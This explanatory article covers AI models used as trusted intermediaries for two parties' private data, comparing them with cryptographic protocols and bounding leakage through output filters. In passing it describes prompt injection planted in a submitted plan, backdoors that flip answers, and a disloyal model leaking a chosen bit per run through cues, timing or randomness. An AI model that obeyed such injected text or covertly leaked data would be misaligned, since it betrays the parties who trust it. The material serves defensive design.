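# Trusting an AI model as go-between for two parties' private data

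## What a trusted third party does and why a model is proposed for the job

An intermediary model is an AI model that takes private data from two parties who distrust each other and returns only an answer that both have agreed to receive. Two research groups might use one to learn whether their unpublished plans compete, without either group reading the other's plan. Cryptographers have worked on this problem since the early 1980s, and their work provides both the standard for judging such a model and the main alternative to it.

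### The ideal third party

In 1982 the computer scientist Andrew Yao described two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their wealth to each other. A friend whom both trust could settle the matter. Each millionaire would tell the friend a number, and the friend would name the richer one and never mention the numbers again. The ideal third party is a perfect version of this friend that computes the agreed function correctly, reveals only the result and keeps nothing.

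In the general problem, *n* parties with private data *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ want the value *y* = *F*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) of an agreed function *F*. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) states two requirements: *y* must be the output of *F* on everyone's data, and no party may learn anything about another honest party's data. Read literally, the second requirement is too strong, because *y* depends on the data and so reveals something about it. The standard definition in cryptography therefore permits whatever *y* reveals. It counts a protocol as secure if an attacker who takes part in it can learn and achieve nothing beyond what the same attacker could with an ideal third party in the protocol's place.

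### Replacing the third party with mathematics

Secure multi-party computation (MPC) is the family of protocols that meet this definition without a third party. The parties first write *F* as a circuit, a network of simple logic gates that each take in bits and output one bit.

Shumailov and colleagues give the example of two companies that want to know how many age ranges they both target, without either revealing which ones it targets. With five ranges, a company that targets the youngest two writes 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. A circuit that compares the two lists needs one AND gate per range and an adder to count the matches. In garbled circuits, a method that goes back to Yao, company A replaces the two possible values on every wire with random keys. It encrypts each gate's table so that somebody with one key for each input can unlock exactly one output key. It then sends company B the scrambled circuit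 and the keys for A's own bits. B gets the keys for its own bits by oblivious transfer, which lets B pick one of two keys without seeing the other and without A learning which it picked. B then works through the circuit gate by gate, seeing only random-looking keys until it reaches the count.

Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson found a method in 1987 that works for any number of parties. Each party splits every secret bit *b* into shares. With two parties, one share is a coin flip *r* and the other is *b* XOR *r*, so either share alone is a random bit. To compute an XOR gate, each party combines the shares it already holds. To compute an AND gate, the parties have to exchange messages, and these exchanges account for most of the overhead. At the end, the parties combine only the shares of the result. The method can compute any function that can be expressed as a circuit.

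The protection described so far works only against a party that follows the rules but studies the messages it receives, which cryptographers call semi-honest. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson added zero-knowledge proofs to protect against a party that breaks the rules. Such a proof convinces somebody that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. Their best-known example uses a graph, which is a set of points joined by lines. The prover claims to have coloured the points with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. The prover shuffles the colours at random and seals each point's colour in a digital envelope. The verifier picks one line, and the prover opens the two envelopes at its ends. The verifier learns nothing about the colouring from seeing two different colours, because the prover reshuffles before every round. A prover without a valid colouring has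 at least one bad line, so with *m* lines the chance of surviving *k* rounds is at most (1 − 1/*m*)^*k*. For 50 lines and 500 rounds that is less than one in 20,000. In MPC, each party uses such proofs to show that its messages follow from the rules and from its sealed input.

### What perfect cryptography leaves open

A party can lie about its input. The protocol does not check a millionaire's figure against a bank statement, and an ideal third party would not catch the lie either, because it knows only what the parties tell it. If a bank has signed a document containing the figure, a zero-knowledge proof can show that the input matches it, but nobody signs research plans in this way.

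The count itself also reveals some information about the other party's data. If a company targets a single age range and the count comes back as 1, it knows that its rival targets that range too. A company willing to lie about its own targets can enter just one range to find out whether its rival targets that range.

Either party can also quit a two-party protocol early. In the garbled circuit above, B may read the count before A does and then break off contact. Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that when two parties flip a coin by exchanging messages, a party who may stop early can always bias the coin, by an amount that shrinks no faster than in inverse proportion to the number of rounds. A protocol that guaranteed both sides their result for every function could be used to flip a fair coin, so no such protocol exists. The guarantee is still possible for some functions, and Gordon, Hazay, Katz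 and Lindell showed in 2008 that the millionaires' comparison is one of them, provided the range of possible amounts is small enough. A third party outside the exchange avoids this problem by sending the result to both sides at once, which is a modest point in favour of having one.

### Tasks without a circuit

Every protocol described so far starts from a circuit, but for many questions nobody knows how to write one. Shumailov and colleagues give the example of deciding whether two research plans compete. The plans have no fixed form, two groups may describe the same work differently, one as a broad programme and the other as a single experiment, and the judgement depends on what the words mean.

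Duddu and He (2026) give another example in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*. Three parties hold private lists of drugs they prescribe: warfarin and aspirin, clopidogrel and naproxen, heparin and diclofenac. They want to know which classes of drug that carry a bleeding risk they all prescribe. Cryptographers have good protocols for finding the items that private lists share, but here those would return nothing, since no drug appears twice. Duddu and He give the expected answer as anticoagulants and NSAIDs (anti-inflammatory painkillers such as naproxen). A pharmacologist might object that clopidogrel acts on platelets and is not strictly an anticoagulant, so even this example answer is open to dispute, and the parties have no formula *F* to check it against.

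Language models handle such questions well. A language model is a program that takes text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. It adds one token (a short word or piece of a word) at a time, using the lengthened text to compute the next. The prompt is the set of instructions given to the model. The context is everything the model works from in one run, here the prompt and both parties' data. Shumailov and colleagues propose having a capable model do the third party's job in an environment that restricts its inputs and outputs.

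A model is also a fixed calculation. It multiplies the numbers that stand for the text by billions of stored numbers, called parameters or weights, and applies some simpler functions in between. This calculation can be written as a circuit, so in principle the two parties could run the model itself under MPC without anyone seeing the data, including whoever owns the computers.

### What it costs to run a model under encryption

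The obstacle is speed. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *PUMA*, ran LLaMA-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, at around five minutes per token on three servers that must not collude. BumbleBee, another system, needs only two parties but takes 832 seconds per token, nearly fourteen minutes, according to Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*.

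Encryption reverses which parts of a model take the most time. The large multiplications, which take most of the time in an ordinary run, need a single round of messages under MPC, while the small steps between them, such as the softmax function that turns scores into proportions, need many. Homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on encrypted data without decrypting it, avoids the messages but also handles these small steps poorly. Yu, Ding and colleagues (2026) found in *ROSETTA* that the small steps took more than 70% of the time per token in an earlier system of this type.

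Das and colleagues collected 62 systems published between 2022 and 2026 and projected the overhead of four of them for a model with 70 billion parameters. Without encryption, a model of that size produces a token in tens of milliseconds.

| System | Time per token, 7–13 billion parameters | Projected at 70 billion | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA: two parties and a dealer | 23–38 s | about 115 s | excludes preparation; 255–419 GB of keys per query, about 1.4 TB at 70 billion |
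| PUMA: three servers | 164 s | about 27 min | excludes reading the prompt; fast local network |
| BumbleBee: two parties | 832 s | about 2.3 h | runs on ordinary processors |
| NEXUS: homomorphic encryption | 52 s, or about 28 min for a single query | about 7.6 min, or about 4 h | lower figures spread the cost over 32 queries |

SIGMA, the fastest entry, relies on a dealer who hands out key material in advance. Two parties who distrust each other would therefore still need a third party, though one with a much smaller job. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) made the same approach 1.24 to 1.50 times faster and also assumes a dealer.

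Without such a helper, computation still takes minutes in the newest results. Yu and colleagues estimate 5.2 to 6.8 minutes per token for Llama-3-8B under homomorphic encryption on one Nvidia A100 graphics processor. They added up timings of separate parts and left out the time to read the prompt. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* that one pass of the same model over an encrypted text of 128 tokens took 366.4 seconds on the newer H100, about 4.5 times faster than an earlier design on the same machine. Their system hides the text but not the weights. Both teams assumed a customer who hides a prompt from a provider and holds the only decryption key. Two parties who each have a secret would have to split that key.

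The time per token for a model of seven or eight billion parameters has barely changed since 2023, although a single server can now do work for which PUMA needed three that do not collude. It is hard to say how much of this is progress in cryptography. Das and colleagues found that only one of 1,891 pairs of systems had published results that could be compared directly. They also found that the largest model anyone had run under full conventional protection has stayed at 13 billion parameters since 2024, while public models have passed a trillion. They project that running a 70-billion-parameter model this way would take between a thousand and a hundred thousand times the usual resources. Of the 62 systems, 55 protect only against semi-honest parties. *From Models to Services* (2026) describes cryptographic inference as the strongest protection it surveys, but notes that most evaluations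 stop at models the size of BERT, a small language model from 2018.

These figures are less of a problem for some uses. A yes or no takes one token, so two groups with very short project descriptions could perhaps wait six minutes for an answer. However, they would be relying on the judgement of a small model, and stronger models often write out long reasoning before they answer. A thousand tokens of reasoning at Yu and colleagues' best speed would take more than three and a half days. Running the model in an enclave, a sealed-off area of a processor, slows it far less. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) measured a 4 to 8% loss in throughput on the H100, but this approach requires trusting the hardware.

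Proving that a model ran correctly also takes a lot of computing time. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports a run of Llama-2-70B, divided into 163 chunks, with proofs for five of them. The proofs took 1,259 seconds to make and 46.3 seconds to check. Running the model in the integer arithmetic that the proofs require took far longer, accounting for 97.4% of the time. Two of the five chunks were fixed and three were chosen at random, so a fault confined to one of the other chunks would have about a one in fifty chance of being sampled.

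### Three ways a model can fail, and three grades of guarantee

If all of this became practical, the two groups could be sure that the agreed model had run on the agreed prompt and that no outsider had seen their plans. They would still depend on the model's output, and a model can fail as a third party even when every calculation is correct.

The model can leak private data by including more than the agreed answer in its output, for example by quoting a line from one group's plan to explain its verdict. Duddu and He found that running a model in an enclave does not prevent this. One party can also manipulate the model through prompt injection. The model receives its instructions and the data as one text, so it may follow a sentence hidden in a research plan that tells it to answer "no". The model can also answer a different question from the agreed one, either because the agreed question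 is too hard for it or because training or tampering has biased it towards one side. Ensuring that no data is kept is mostly up to the surrounding system, since an ordinary run does not change the model's weights but the operator's logs may hold the entire context.

Safeguards against these failures differ in how much they depend on the model's behavior, and some hold whatever the model does. For example, if ordinary code outside the model blocks every output except "first" and "second", the answer to the millionaires can carry at most one bit of information, even if the model is malicious. The parties must still trust that code and make sure that nothing else, such as the running time, reveals information.

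Other guarantees hold only if the model works as intended. The same filter lets the answer "first" through even when the second millionaire is richer, so the correctness of the answer depends on the model alone. If the parties agree to receive a written explanation instead of a single word, much of their privacy also depends on the model.

Tests are the only support for many claims about how a model behaves. Testers might find that a model resists 990 of 1,000 hostile inputs. That result is evidence about those inputs and that version of the model, and an attacker can look for an input the testers did not try. A cryptographic proof, by contrast, covers every attack within its stated limits, including attacks nobody has thought of yet, as long as its mathematical assumption holds.

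Shumailov and colleagues accept that their proposal offers weaker, more heuristic guarantees than cryptography. They consider part of this weakness permanent, because a request in ordinary language need not correspond to any exact function *F*. This imprecision affects correctness more than privacy. For the two research groups, a filter that passes only "yes" or "no" limits what the answer can reveal, whatever the model does. But no equally strong proof can show that a "yes" is correct, because nobody has defined "compete" precisely enough.

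## Setting up a model as the intermediary

In January 2025, Shumailov and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind proposed a general design for using a model in place of the third party. Their Trusted Capable Model Environment (TCME) is a closed system in which an agreed model reads both parties' private data, while ordinary code controls what enters and leaves.

### One run, from agreement to answer

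Before submitting any data, the parties agree on a model, a prompt, rules on what each party may submit (input constraints) and rules on which answers may be released (output constraints). For the two millionaires, Shumailov and colleagues suggest Gemma, a family of models whose weights Google publishes. The prompt begins 'Say "first" if A is bigger than B and "second" otherwise', and the two amounts follow. Both amounts must be 32-bit integers, and the only permitted outputs are "first" and "second".

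Suppose Alice has 5 million dollars and Bob has 3 million. Each sends their figure to the environment over an encrypted connection. Code checks that both figures are whole numbers in the permitted range and writes them into the prompt. The model reads the prompt and answers "first". Code then checks that the answer is one of the two permitted words and sends it to Alice and Bob, and the environment erases the figures. If the model had written that Alice is richer by 2 million, the code would have blocked that answer.

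Restricting the input matters here as much as restricting the output. Bob cannot hide an instruction to the model in a 32-bit integer, which is too small to hold a sentence, but a research plan has plenty of room for one.

If the two amounts are equal, the correct output under this prompt is "second", so "second" means only that Bob has at least as much as Alice. The parties also need a rule for runs in which the model produces neither word, because an error message is in effect a third answer.

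### What the design requires and what it assumes

Shumailov and colleagues require three properties. The first is statelessness, meaning the model keeps nothing from one run to the next. Nobody can extract Alice's wealth from it later, and it cannot treat Bob differently because of something he submitted last month. The second is explicit control of information flow. The parties agree in advance on the route data may take, and they need a way to verify that the system used the agreed model, prompt and constraints. The third is a trustworthy and capable model, which can do the task and does it as the parties expect.

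One imagined intermediary is a chip with an openly published model built into it. The parties X-ray the chip and compare the image with the blueprints. Its memory loses its contents when the power goes off, a metal cage blocks radio signals, and the only possible output is a number from 1 to 10. Each measure protects the data or the model's integrity, but none ensures that the number is correct, so the parties have to establish the model's ability separately.

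Shumailov and colleagues say that all three properties are only partly achievable today. Nvidia's H100 and H200 processors, for example, had no mechanism to guarantee statelessness, so an operator would have to switch the machine off and on between runs. Some commercial services promise not to keep inputs after a query, but a user who relies on that promise alone is trusting the operator. InfoQ (2025) reported that Google makes this promise for Private AI Compute, its service for processing a single user's queries on protected hardware.

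The threat model, which sets out the attacks a design should withstand, assumes that the environment is isolated, that its filters and communication channels are secure, and that nobody can tamper with the code that controls the flow of information. It also assumes that somebody has already checked that the AI model has no known vulnerabilities or backdoors and does the task acceptably well. A backdoor is a hidden behavior that someone has trained into a model and that a particular input triggers.

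The assumption about vetting is the hardest to meet, because whoever plants a backdoor will try to hide it. Shumailov and colleagues add that monitoring tools could stop a run if they detect an attack. But if a backdoor changes a "yes" to a "no", the output looks like any other "no".

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2025), in *AIs as Trusted Third Parties*, is more relaxed about vetting and suggests that Alice and Bob test the model in their own labs until they are satisfied that it is fair and accurate. This requires a model that both can copy, and full attestation also favors open models. But Bob can use his copy to search for inputs that mislead the model, and then submit one of them. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge this drawback of open models but do not resolve it.

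### The comparison with cryptography

Shumailov and colleagues compare their design with MPC and zero-knowledge proofs on four points.

| | TCME | MPC | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Loosely defined tasks over private data | An exact function of several parties' data | One party convinces others without revealing its input |
| Basis of trust | A capable and trustworthy model | Mathematical assumptions, or parties that do not collude | Proven soundness and zero knowledge |
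| Communication | Grows in proportion to the input; one round | Can grow more slowly than the input; can take a fixed number of rounds | Can stay constant; can need no exchange |
| Computation | A run of the model | Depends on the size and depth of the circuit | Depends on the size and depth of the circuit |

The entry on trust understates what the parties must trust in a TCME, since they also rely on the hardware and the filters. Shumailov and colleagues concede that cryptography probably takes less computation for small, structured problems, but they expect this to reverse as problems grow. In the earlier example of two companies counting the age ranges they both target, finer ranges require a bigger circuit, while they expect the model's computation to stay roughly constant.

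This is a weak example for their case because each extra range adds only one AND gate and a little more addition, and the model also has to read the longer lists. Their argument is much stronger for research plans, where nobody can write the circuit.

The age example also shows how easily parties can choose a loose output constraint. Shumailov and colleagues permit any floating-point number as the answer, although with five ranges the only possible counts are the whole numbers from 0 to 5. A floating-point number usually takes up 32 bits, more than enough to encode the other company's entire list. Restricting the output to the six possible counts would not exclude any correct answer.

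### Competing projects and a confidential audit

Senior members of different academic research groups have traditionally met to make sure that their students are not chasing the same result. Shumailov and colleagues argue that this no longer works well in fields that grow as fast as machine learning, and they propose using a TCME instead. Each group submits an encrypted list of texts describing its current projects, and the environment decrypts the lists inside an enclave. Models in the enclave exchange messages until they agree on an answer, or stop if they cannot. A separate enclave checks that only a single yes or no leaves the environment.

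The groups can't check the model's answer when they receive it, because that would mean reading each other's plans. After a wrong "yes", they will probably talk and discover that their projects differ, but by then each may have revealed more than it wanted to. A wrong "no" may go unnoticed until one group publishes.

The other main example is a regulator who wants to know whether a firm protects personal data as it claims, for instance by never storing passwords unencrypted. The firm does not want to show the regulator its code. The two agree on a model and a prompt and build both into the system. The model can read the code and the database but cannot change them. It may output only "YES" or "NO", and both sides receive a notice if it finds a violation.

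The suggested prompt tells the model to output "YES" only if the firm stores private user data in a way that would endanger customers after a break-in. A model that always answered "NO" would satisfy this instruction as written. A better prompt would also say when the model must answer "YES". The regulator also needs some assurance that the code in the environment is the code the firm really runs, because no model can establish this from the text alone.

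The model is easier to test for an audit of this kind than for the check for competing projects. The regulator can run the model on sample systems with known faults and count how many it misses. To run a similar test, the research groups would first have to agree on what counts as competing.

### The graph-colouring test of 2025

Shumailov and colleagues ran one experiment, on the three-colouring problem, which zero-knowledge proofs already solve. In a TCME, the prover would show the colouring to the model, and the model would tell the verifier whether every line joins two points of different colours.

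The researchers generated 1,000 random graphs with 5 to 25 points, in which any two points had a 10% chance of being joined. They gave each graph to Gemini-1.5-Flash, a small and fast Google model from 2024, as an adjacency matrix, a grid showing which points are joined. The model had to judge whether a colouring was valid, answering "YES" or "NO" without writing any code. It was right in 35% of cases. Of the colourings it accepted, 83% were valid (its precision), but it accepted only 14% of the valid colourings (its recall).

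Together these percentages imply that about 73% of the colourings were valid. Assuming one colouring per graph, the results were roughly as follows.

| | Model answered "YES" | Model answered "NO" |
|---|---|---|
| Valid colouring | 102 | 629 |
| Invalid colouring | 21 | 248 |

A program that always printed "YES" would have scored 73%, more than twice the model's score. A "YES" from the model raised the chance that a colouring was valid from 73% to 83%, so the relatively high precision that Shumailov and colleagues point out is less impressive than it sounds. A "NO" gave the verifier almost no information, because 28% of the rejected colourings were invalid, compared with 27% of all colourings. An honest prover always passes the zero-knowledge proof.

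The wording of the prompt may have caused some of the errors. Its instructions number the colours from 1 to 3, but its example uses 0, 1 and 2, so a model that took the instructions literally could reject a valid colouring for containing a 0. The matrix may also have been a poor choice of format. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GTA*, gave eight models the same graph problems in four formats and found that matrices worked best for graphs with many lines and plain sentences worked best for graphs with few. When the task was to decide whether points in a sparse graph were connected, accuracy ranged from 60.5% to 89.1% depending on the format.

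Another likely reason Gemini-1.5-Flash rejected many valid colourings is that it invented lines between points. According to *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-4 typically picked two points of the same colour that no line joined, claimed that they were joined, and declared the colouring invalid.

### Exact checks with current models

The 2025 result is a poor guide to what models can do now, though none of the newer tests repeats it exactly. Models that write out their reasoning before answering can go through a graph line by line, which Gemini-1.5-Flash could not do. However, *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features* (2025) reports that every reasoning model tested sometimes invented lines when solving colouring problems. By May 2026, the strongest models did well on such problems in *Stress-Testing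 the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), but models outside the top eight scored below 50%.

Models still have trouble with large inputs. Tran and Saparov (2026), in *GraphNIAH*, gave eight models long texts describing which scientific papers cite which others, and asked whether a chain of citations connects two papers. When the question involved a chain of 16 or 32 papers, the GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.5 models did no better than guessing, mostly because they answered "no". More reasoning effort did not reliably help. Two banks would be asking a very similar question if they wanted to know whether a chain of transfers links two of their accounts.

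The 25-point graphs in the 2025 test are tiny by comparison, with about 30 lines on average. A strong current model would probably check most colourings of them correctly, but that is a weak guarantee when a short program can check every one correctly.

### Letting the model write the check

Shumailov and colleagues noticed that Gemini-1.5-Flash wrote correct code for checking a colouring more often than it gave a correct verdict itself, and they suggest combining models with ordinary computing and cryptography. The code is short. *BeyondBench* (2025) includes a version that goes through the graph's lines one at a time and reports an error if both ends of a line have the same colour. Its running time is proportional to the size of the graph.

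Newer results support the suggestion. *MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 329 hard combinatorial problems, some of which involved finding colourings. With access to Python and standard solving software, GPT-5.5's score rose from 66.9% to 80.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 18.5% to 70.5%. The average gain was 28 percentage points for the six leading models and about 20 for all twelve, though one model did slightly worse with the tools.

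Models also make mistakes when they write checking programs. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 19 models write programs to judge solutions to 222 tasks, such as making a booking with software tools or repairing code. GPT-6 Astra came first in their main comparison, with programs that rejected 94.6% of the invalid solutions but accepted only 67.4% of the valid ones. Many programs required details that the task left open. In the records the team analysed, around nine in ten wrong rejections came from programs that rejected every solution to a task.

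The two parties can catch this fault before they submit any private data. For a colouring program, they could try a triangle with three different colours, which must pass, and a triangle with two points of the same colour, which must fail. They can also read the program, or have someone they trust read it, which nobody can do with a model's weights.

The program should then receive the private data directly from the environment. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) reports tests in which GPT-4.1 sometimes altered texts when passing them to checking programs. These alterations accounted for all 23 cases in which the system wrongly approved a text.

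Once the parties have a program they accept, they can run it in an enclave, or turn it into a circuit and run it under MPC, where no third party sees the data. The model only writes the program, so the parties can inspect its output beforehand and no longer have to rely on its behavior during the run.

A formal proof that the program is correct would be better still, but models are far from producing one reliably. In *VeriContest* (2026), a benchmark built from competitive-programming problems, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code from a description in 97.5% of cases. It wrote a correct formal specification, an exact statement of what the code should do, in 57.2% of cases, and produced the specification, code and proof together in only 6.8%.

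None of this works for the research groups, because they cannot state exactly what the program should do. But some tasks can be divided between a model and an ordinary program. For the three lists of drugs, the model could assign each drug to a class, and the program could then find the classes common to all three lists. The model could still misclassify a drug, but the comparison would be exact.

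### What the parties still have to trust

Shumailov and colleagues accept that their design replaces one trusted third party with another, but they argue that the nature of the trust changes. Parties using a TCME rely on the model's abilities and on constraints that limit what it can store or reveal, rather than on a human go-between's honesty.

A model can answer questions that nobody has a ten-line program for, such as Schneier's example of which of two business plans is the riskier investment. The privacy constraints don't depend on using a model, since erasing memory and filtering outputs work the same way for a ten-line program. Two objections are right about the constraints but don't address questions like Schneier's. A commenter on his post objected that Alice and Bob could do without the model and agree on a trivial program that compares their incomes and forgets them. The blog post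 *Artificial Intelligences as Trusted Third Parties (AI as TTPs)* (2025) objects more broadly that a TCME can do nothing that any other computation under the same privacy controls could not.

Constraints on the model can replace some of the trust the parties would otherwise need to place in it to keep their data secret. A machine can erase its memory of a number, which a person cannot do on request. A filter can also limit the model's output to the words "first" and "second", whereas a person who promised to say only one of those words might later reveal more. Shumailov and colleagues call their guarantees of both privacy and correctness heuristic, but this understates the protection the filter provides.

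The parties still have to trust people, though. Another commenter on Schneier's post asked how the parties would know that anyone had deleted the model. Shumailov and colleagues suggest choosing a host whom all participants trust to act fairly, which restores much of the trust in a person or institution that they set out to replace. Attestation can reduce this dependence on the host, but the parties then rely on the hardware's manufacturer.

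The parties still depend on the model for a correct answer. Once they ask for a written explanation, they also depend on it for most of the secrecy, because no simple filter can distinguish harmless sentences from revealing ones.

This setup only partly ensures fairness. Shumailov and colleagues say that a model in their imaginary machine could not identify a user and discriminate against them, because it sees only the submitted data. That is true when the data is just two integers. But a research plan may well reveal which group wrote it through its topic, its methods or the earlier work it builds on, and a model trained on published papers may recognize the group.

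A model is easier to trust than a person in one respect, because the parties can run the same copy thousands of times on invented cases and swap the order of the two plans to see whether the verdict changes. A human mediator would remember the earlier rounds of such a test. But the parties still have to judge how closely the invented cases resemble the plans they will submit.

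## How much the permitted answer can reveal

An output constraint limits how much a run can reveal, and the limit depends only on how many answers the constraint permits. The parties can therefore calculate this limit before the run without knowing anything about the model. The calculation comes from quantitative information flow, the branch of computer science that measures leakage.

### Counting the possible answers

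Suppose Bob gets one guess at Alice's secret. Before the run, his best guess is the secret's most likely value. *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (Smith, 2009) calls the probability of that value the secret's vulnerability. After the run, Bob guesses the value that is most likely given the answer he saw. Smith measures leakage by how much seeing the answer improves Bob's chance of guessing correctly, on average over all answers.

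With *N* permitted answers, his chance can grow at most *N*-fold. Let P(*x*) be the probability of the secret *x* before the run, and P(*y*|*x*) the probability that the system gives the answer *y* when the secret is *x*. Bob's chance of being right after the run is the left-hand side of

Σ_y max_x P(*x*) P(*y*|*x*) ≤ Σ_y max_x P(*x*) = *N* × max_x P(*x*).

The inequality holds because no probability P(*y*|*x*) exceeds 1, so each of the *N* terms is at most Bob's original chance. In bits, where one bit stands for one doubling, the leakage is at most log₂ *N*. The derivation doesn't depend on how the system chooses its answer, so the bound applies whether the model is honest, faulty or malicious.

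If Alice's fortune is equally likely to be any 32-bit integer, an answer of "first" or "second" improves Bob's chance of guessing it from one in 4.3 billion to at most one in 2.1 billion. That chance is an average over the possible answers, and a single answer can reveal everything. Suppose the secret is a number from 1 to 1,000 and Bob asks whether it is 417. A "yes" reveals the secret but comes only one time in a thousand, and a "no" leaves 999 candidates. Overall, his chance of guessing correctly is two in a thousand, double what it was before he asked.

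Smith chose this measure because the usual one, the average number of bits leaked, can make a dangerous system look safe. He describes a program that outputs the whole secret if that secret is divisible by 8, and otherwise outputs 1. For an 800-bit secret, the program leaks about 100 bits on average, yet one time in eight it reveals the whole secret. By Smith's measure, it leaks about 797 bits. *Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) proves that the limit of log₂ *N* also applies to the average measure, so the parties can use the limit with either measure.

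Bob may also want something other than the exact secret, such as Alice's fortune to within 10%, or a related fact, such as who funds a research group. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (Mestel, 2019) describes the "miracle" theorem, which extends the limit to any such goal, whatever Bob already knows. *Capacity* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2020), a chapter of the textbook *The Science of Quantitative Information Flow*, explains that this generality makes the worst case worth studying, because a defender rarely knows what an attacker knows or wants.

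| Permitted answers | *N* | Most that one run can leak |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" or "no" | 2 | 1 bit |
| "Yes", "no" or an error message | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| A count from 0 to 5 | 6 | 2.58 bits |
| A number from 1 to 10 | 10 | 3.32 bits |
| Any 32-bit floating-point number | about 4.3 billion | 32 bits |
| 200 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 | 10^1000 | about 3,322 bits |

The limit in the last row is too high to be useful, because 3,322 bits can hold more than a hundred 32-bit fortunes. A written explanation will usually reveal far less than that, but the only way to know how much is to measure it.

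Even a one-bit answer can reveal a whole secret. If a competitor thinks a company is equally likely to be for sale or not, a truthful "yes" or "no" raises the competitor's chance of being right from 50% to 100%. The limit therefore doesn't protect a yes-or-no secret, though it strongly protects a long one.

### Asking again with a different number

The limit applies to one run. Over *k* runs, the parties can see up to *N*^*k* different sequences of answers, so at most *k* log₂ *N* bits can leak. In the millionaires' comparison, Bob can reach this maximum if he may enter a new figure each time.

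Alice has 5 million dollars and the permitted range is 0 to 4,294,967,295. Bob enters the midpoint, 2,147,483,647, and the answer is "second", so Alice's fortune is in the lower half. He then enters the midpoint of that half and keeps halving the range in this way. After ten runs he knows that she has between 4,194,304 and 8,388,607 dollars, after twenty he has a range of 4,096 dollars, and after 32 he knows the exact figure.

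Neither an ideal third party nor MPC would prevent this, because every answer is correct and Bob receives nothing except the agreed result.

The wording of the question strongly affects how fast information leaks. Smith compares this search with guessing a password, where each answer reveals only whether a guess was right. Thirty-two password guesses can distinguish 33 cases, while 32 comparisons can distinguish 4.3 billion. By Smith's measure, both questions leak one bit when asked once, which he sees as a weakness of describing a question by a single number. Mestel proved that in fully predictable systems with a finite memory, leakage grows either in proportion to the number of steps or only with the logarithm of that number. He also proved that an efficient algorithm can tell which. A language model has far too many possible states for this analysis, so the parties should assume the faster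 growth.

The simplest defence is to make Bob fix his figure before the first run, for example by sealing it in a digital envelope, and to refuse any later change. The environment also needs to count runs, and it should tie the count to Alice's data rather than Bob's account, since Bob could return under another name or send a colleague. This creates some tension with statelessness, because the model must keep nothing from any run but the count has to be stored somewhere outside it. An operator who can reset the count can give Bob unlimited runs.

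### Spending the permitted bit on another question

Suppose a company wants to buy a patent. The buyer submits the most it would pay, and the seller submits a file that includes its reserve price, the lowest offer it would accept. They agree that the model will say only whether a deal is possible. A model secretly loyal to the buyer could instead answer "yes" if the reserve price is above $5 million and "no" otherwise. The filter would pass either word, and the seller would see nothing unusual.

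The buyer still gets only one bit, but a disloyal model can choose which bit. If the file hints at whether the seller is short of cash, the model could use its answer to reveal that. The seller should therefore treat everything in the file as exposed, including parts unrelated to the agreed question. If the seller may submit only the reserve price as an integer, the model has nothing else to reveal.

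A disloyal model can leak more over repeated runs even if the inputs are fixed. An honest program would give the same answer every time, so the buyer would learn nothing new. A disloyal model could reveal a different bit in each run, and ten runs would be enough to place a reserve price below 10.24 million dollars to the nearest 10,000. Because it keeps no memory between runs, it would need a cue, such as a date in the prompt, to select the next bit. Without a cue, it could still leak information if its answers involve any randomness, by answering "yes" more often when the price is higher. The only defence that works in every case is a firm cap on the number of runs.

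### Silence, delay and refusal

*N* has to count every outcome that an outsider can tell apart, including the absence of a message. Shumailov and colleagues give the example of a landlord who wants to know about damage to a business property without watching the tenant. A model reviews the camera recordings at the end of each day, and both sides receive a notice only if its answer is "YES". They describe this as a way to minimize intrusion. But the landlord knows that the check happens daily, so a day without a notice means "NO". A malicious model could therefore leak up to 365 bits a year, the same as if it sent a "YES" or "NO" every evening.

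Silence is also more ambiguous than an explicit "NO", because it may mean that the system has crashed or that somebody has covered the camera. Sending a message of the same length at the same hour every day would avoid this problem without revealing any more.

The delay before an answer can carry much more information than the answer itself. If an observer can tell which second of a minute a "yes" or "no" arrives in, there are 120 possible outcomes and up to 6.9 bits can leak. Even an honest model can leak information this way, since it may reason for longer about some plans than others. Releasing every answer at a fixed time prevents this leak to anyone who sees only the answer. Shumailov and colleagues warn that an attacker close to the machine could also measure its power use or electromagnetic signals, which calls for other defences.

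A refusal can also reveal information. If a model declines to read a research plan because the plan mentions a dangerous virus, the other group learns something about its contents. The filter could convert everything except a clear "yes" into "no". This brings the number of outcomes back to two, but it turns some failures into wrong answers that nobody can recognize as failures.

### Adding noise to the answer

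When even one bit is too much, a program outside the model can randomise the answer. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, gives this an exact meaning. A system is ε-differentially private if, for every answer *y* and any two secrets *x* and *x*′ that it should hide from each other,

P(*y*|*x*) ≤ e^ε × P(*y*|*x*′).

At ε = 0 the answer is independent of the secret and therefore useless. The larger ε is, the more the answer can reveal.

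For a yes-or-no answer, the standard method is randomised response. The program passes on the model's answer with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε) and otherwise sends the opposite. At ε = 1, this probability is 2.718 / 3.718, or about 73%. The ratio of the two probabilities, about 73% and 27%, is exactly e, the maximum the definition allows at ε = 1.

Suppose a research group thinks there is a 10% chance that another group is doing the same work. A noised "yes" at ε = 1 raises this to only 23%. This protection holds even if the model is malicious, because the model can only choose the bit that the program then randomises. For this to work, the program must draw its random numbers where the model cannot influence or predict them.

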